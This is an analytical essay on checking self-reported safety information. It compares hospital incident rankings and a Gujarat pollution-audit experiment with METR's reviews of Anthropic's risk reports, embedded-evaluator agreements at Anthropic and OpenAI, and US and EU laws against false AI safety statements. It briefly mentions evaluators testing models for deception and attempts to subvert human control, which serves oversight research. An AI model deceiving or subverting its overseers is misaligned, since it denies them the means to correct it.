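Ranking trusts by how few incidents they reported would have been a mistake. Suppose staff at one hospital report 600 of 800 incidents, while staff at another report 300 of 1,200. The first hospital is safer and more candid, but its count makes it look twice as dangerous. Hutchinson and colleagues (2009) found that English hospitals with higher reporting rates tended to have staff who thought better of the safety culture, and that reporting rates had no apparent link with death rates. A high count is therefore some evidence that staff report candidly, but very little evidence that the hospital is dangerous.

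The number of incidents a trust reports stops being good evidence of candour once trusts are ranked on it. A trust that wants a higher count can encourage staff to report every late meal and missing form, which does the trust no harm but makes serious errors harder to find. If it wants a lower count, it can discourage staff from reporting at all. The league reduced this problem by relying heavily on what staff said, which managers cannot simply write themselves.

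But the staff survey can also mislead. The league counted it against a hospital when nurses candidly reported that it punished people for speaking up, so a hospital whose staff were too frightened or too loyal to complain looked more open. Staff had answered the 2015 survey before the league appeared, so they had little reason to soften their answers. In later years, both they and their managers would have known that a frank reply could put the hospital in the bottom group.

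Publicly shaming 32 trusts to reduce the fear of blame was also somewhat contradictory. Defenders could fairly answer that patients deserve to know where staff are afraid to report errors, and that boards might otherwise ignore the problem. The league doesn't seem to have lasted long enough to test either view, since there appears to have been no second edition.

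## Checking reports from outside: auditors, embedded evaluators and penalties for false statements

Medicare kept its star ratings for nursing homes but got more accurate staffing figures by using payroll records instead of forms the homes filled out themselves. This suggests that accuracy depends more on checking than on ranking. But outside checks can also fail. In Gujarat, India, factories had to hire auditors to measure their pollution, and many of the auditors reported false figures.

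### When factories paid their own auditors

Gujarat required its more polluting factories to submit an outside audit every year. Each factory chose and paid its own auditor. The state's pollution regulator could close a factory for serious violations, so an auditor who reported one was likely to lose a customer.

Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, describe a two-year experiment that altered this arrangement. They worked with the regulator and randomly divided 473 factories into two groups. One group went on hiring auditors as before. The researchers made four changes for the other:

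- they assigned an auditor to each factory at random;
- a central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee;
- a separate team repeated a random sample of the auditors' measurements;
- in the second year, auditors earned more if their figures matched the repeat measurements.

Under the old arrangement, the auditors' figures clustered just below the legal limit. They reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particulates (dust and soot from chimneys), but repeat measurements showed that 59% did. Auditors under the new rules were 80% less likely to report a reading as within the limit when it was over. Firms that audited under both sets of rules were more truthful under the new ones, so the improvement did not depend on finding more honest auditors.

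The factories' emissions then fell by about a fifth of a standard deviation relative to the other group, and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts.

The experiment is strong evidence that better checking can improve accuracy without a ranking. It cannot show that checking matters more than ranking, because no group of factories received public grades. It also cannot show which of the four changes had the largest effect. Pollution is easier to check than most claims about AI safety. A second team can measure the same chimney and expect a similar figure, whereas two careful evaluators may read the same test logs and disagree about how dangerous a model is.

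### Anthropic's risk reports and its internal data

In 2026 the nonprofit evaluator METR checked parts of two risk reports by Anthropic against evidence from inside the company.

In the first, from February, Anthropic argued that its model Claude Opus 4.6 posed very little risk of causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) found Anthropic's evidence inadequate and agreed with the conclusion only because of evidence that had appeared since the model's release, including METR's own tests. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of how its staff used the model, and METR criticised the survey's small sample, framing and coarse questions. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as a negative one. METR expected Anthropic to revise the public report, and wrote a second review to cover the planned changes.

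Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) for August raised the harder question of how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic's safety policy sets a threshold for this. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company reaches the threshold when it observes or expects progress at twice the fastest rate sustained before AI contributed much, and AI is a plausible cause. METR read both the public and private versions of the report. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares the two.

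| Source | How much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research |
|---|---|
| Public report | Significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2" |
| Private report | By a little less than 2, an estimate more likely too high than too low, but "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall" |
| METR's calculation from one indicator in the private report | 1.97 |

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees with Anthropic that the company's mid-July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but adds that "it is plausible that they had crossed their early warning threshold". METR also found that the public report had understated the speed-up, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

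The public sentence matched Anthropic's central estimate, but Anthropic left out how uncertain that estimate was. Readers most needed to know about the uncertainty because the figure was so close to the threshold. A panel of graders with only the public report could not have noticed the omission.

#### METR's own estimate

METR also estimated the speed-up itself. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks from 12 August, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026). They held about fifteen interviews and studied internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. They did not ask to try the unreleased models, and Anthropic could turn down individual requests for information.

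Most of the team concluded that by October Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025, though the team would not have been surprised by a figure near 1.3 or 3 times. This estimate does not by itself contradict the August report, because it concerns a later date and uses a different baseline. It compares Anthropic's progress with an earlier period, whereas the August figure, as Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) describes it, compared the pace of research with what it would have been without AI. The direct evidence of understatement is the difference between the two versions of the report.

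METR's work also shows how much an answer can depend on the question. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said on average that the best internal model made them about 12 times faster at their own work. That figure could be right even if the company as a whole sped up much less, since a researcher who sets up an experiment in an afternoon may still wait days for the computers to run it. But a questionnaire limited to staff impressions would have badly misled outsiders about the company's progress.

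#### What readers could not see

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that "Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence we found most informative". Anthropic said it did so because the information could help other developers speed up. METR was still able to publish its main conclusions about risk and identify where the redactions mattered.

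Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder who oversees its safety policy, wrote in a post that many of METR's conclusions matched his own. According to an Associated Press report that Brinsa cites, McCandlish accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check but defended them on the grounds that the material was commercially sensitive. He also wrote that "it's hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up the research. METR conceded that readers had to rely on its judgment "much more than would be ideal".

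Anthropic's public position has since moved closer to METR's. Earlier in the week that METR published its reports, the company said in a securities filing that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In an amended filing on 10 November, it said it had met the threshold, basing this on the progress it expected rather than on what it had observed from current models. METR's investigation may have contributed to the change. But the first filing came before METR's reports, and a company about to sell shares has its own legal reasons to disclose this kind of information.

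### The terms on which evaluators get in

In October 2026 Anthropic began giving a team from METR access similar to an employee's. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment and internal tools (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools*, 2026). Anthropic can require them to redact certain sensitive findings but cannot veto their reports, as Boero emphasises in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026). Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) states that evaluators should not hold shares in the company or depend on it financially.

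Giving up the veto was a real concession, because Anthropic had kept one over a METR review published that same month. That review covered the August report's section on misalignment, the danger that a model will pursue aims its developer did not intend. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) states that Anthropic made no redactions and that the reviewers changed none of their conclusions. But the reviewers had worked only from the internal version of the report. Anthropic redacted much more from the study of research speed, for which METR had seen much more. Deeper access may therefore give the evaluator a better answer without giving the public much more evidence.

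OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, from November, announced agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. These organisations publish their own findings, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Neither company's announced terms include a grade or a ranking.

Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, has described its terms in the most detail. Its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* covers six weeks of work, starting in early December, on how well OpenAI tests its models for deception and similar behaviour.

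| Question | Transluce's agreement with OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Who chooses the staff? | Transluce proposes them and OpenAI must approve them |
| Who pays? | Transluce takes no payment, but OpenAI covers computing, devices and workspace |
| What can they see? | A handful of models, selected tests and past records, with OpenAI deciding on requests for more |
| Who controls the report? | Transluce, although OpenAI can ask it to redact non-public information |
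| What can't they publish? | Any results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Who sees the full findings? | A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board |

The ban on publishing results about internal models is a serious limitation, because outsiders have no other way to test those models. But Transluce will disclose which requests OpenAI refused and how the refusals affected its conclusions. It also says that its access is not comparable to an employee's.

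Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised that kind of access in September. In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed to have permission to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. OpenAI replied that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

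Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months investigating whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control. Apollo has agreed on a list of OpenAI employees its team may speak to freely. The evaluators must involve OpenAI before having a substantive conversation with anyone else who approaches them.

Under terms quoted in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), the embedded evaluators also cannot publish what an employee tells them unless OpenAI formally confirms it or they establish it independently. This protects OpenAI from careless remarks, but it may also keep the most candid evidence out of the evaluators' reports. Apollo can still report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, and OpenAI cannot demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable.

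### How these terms compare with Gujarat's

| Gujarat's audits under the new rules | Embedded evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI |
|---|---|
| Researchers assigned auditors at random | Each company chooses its evaluators |
| A central fund paid the auditors | METR took no payment for its study of research speed, and Transluce takes none |
| A separate team repeated some measurements | No outside team repeats the evaluators' work |
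| Accurate auditors earned more | Evaluators gain or lose only reputation |
| Audits went to a regulator that could close a factory | Reports go to the public and the company |

An evaluator that refuses payment avoids the most obvious conflict of interest. But an auditor in Gujarat lied to keep a customer, and an unpaid evaluator may still want to keep its access. The company decides whether to renew that access, so the evaluator could lose its next project if it writes a harsh report.

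Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR is not independent, has too few staff, and has only authority that Anthropic can revoke. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees. Gyges points out that accountants' independence rules would treat some of these ties as conflicts. METR has also conceded that a developer could game the methods it used in its first review of an Anthropic risk report, in 2025.

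METR's 2026 findings are evidence against the strongest version of this criticism. In May, METR called Anthropic's evidence inadequate, and in November it disclosed the understatement and the scale of the redactions. The auditors in Gujarat rarely reported anything so unwelcome to the factories that paid them. Still, a few critical reports don't establish what an evaluator would do if a finding put all of its access at risk.

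Goodfire's position is less clear. Its main readers will be OpenAI's researchers, and Mowshowitz thinks the arrangement looks more like contract work than an independent assessment. He also cites a report that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire and that Goodfire turned it down.

The biggest difference from the Gujarat audits is the lack of repeat measurements. Auditors in Gujarat knew that a second team could repeat their measurements and catch a dishonest auditor. When Anthropic redacts the evidence behind METR's conclusions, no outsider can check METR's work in the same way. Giving a second evaluator or a government body the unredacted files would provide some of that check without publishing anything a competitor could use.

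### What the law says about false safety statements

Evaluators can embarrass a company that misleads the public, but only a government can fine it. California, New York and the European Union each penalise some false statements about AI safety.

| Law | Which statements it covers | Maximum penalty | When it applies |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, how the company manages it, or whether it follows its own safety framework | $1 million per violation | Since January 2026 |
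| New York's RAISE Act | False statements in the safety reporting that the law requires | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | From January 2027 |
| EU AI Act | Incorrect, incomplete or misleading information that a provider of general-purpose AI gives the European Commission on request | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | Fines possible since August 2026 |

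SB 53's penalty applies to the largest developers, and only California's attorney general can seek it. The law exempts statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable in the circumstances. A million-dollar penalty is very little to a company that spends billions on computing, but a public finding that it misled people about catastrophic risk might harm it much more.

The EU can impose far larger fines, but the rule in the table covers only what companies tell the regulator, not a boast in a blog post or an omission from a Hiroshima report. General consumer law may apply to some misleading public claims. The rule's mention of "incomplete" information is useful because a company can mislead a regulator using only true statements.

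None of these laws appears to have led to a fine or court judgment for a false safety statement. New York's is not yet in force, and the EU has been able to fine these companies for only four months. The researchers who studied the Hiroshima reports wanted a similar ban on deception in those reports, but a ban deters companies only if they expect to be caught.

### Whether liability makes companies vaguer

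An early dispute over SB 53 was about the wording of a company's own safety framework. In February 2026 the Midas Project, a watchdog group, alleged that OpenAI had broken the law by releasing its coding model GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI had rated the model's hacking ability as high, and the group argued that OpenAI's framework therefore required extra safeguards against the model acting on its own. OpenAI denied breaking the law. It said the wording was ambiguous and that the safeguards were necessary only for models that could also work autonomously for long periods.

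OpenAI may well have been describing what it had always meant, but the dispute shows why a company's lawyers might prefer loose wording. SB 53 adds to this incentive because it penalises companies for breaking their own frameworks as well as for lying about them. A company that promises "ten days of outside testing before any staff use a model" could break the law with one early login, while almost nothing could break a promise of "appropriate testing at each stage".

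Lyon and Maxwell's model predicts that some companies will say nothing when the penalty for half-truths is high. SB 53 limits this by requiring the largest developers to publish a framework and report on their new models, though they can still be vague. They can redact trade secrets and sensitive security details, but they must describe and justify the redactions as far as those concerns allow. They must also keep the full text for five years, so an investigator can later compare what a company published with what it removed.

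The exemption for good faith should also help honest companies be specific. American securities law has protected company forecasts in a similar way since 1995, partly because Congress worried that fear of lawsuits was discouraging companies from making them. A forecast can qualify if the company adds meaningful warnings about what might go wrong. Critics complain that many of these warnings have become standard paragraphs that give investors little information, so protection from lawsuits does not guarantee candour either.

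No one has yet measured whether AI companies' safety documents became vaguer after SB 53 took effect. Several companies have weakened their promises to pause development. The law may have prompted this, but competition could explain it just as well. Researchers could compare the old and new frameworks and count how many promises in each include a specific test, date or number.

Anthropic's August report shows how much a company can leave out at little legal risk. An attorney general would struggle to punish the phrase "not yet by a factor of 2", since it agreed with the company's central estimate and Anthropic could claim good faith. METR had read the private version, so it could tell readers that Anthropic itself thought the true figure might be higher, without having to prove that the phrase was unlawful.
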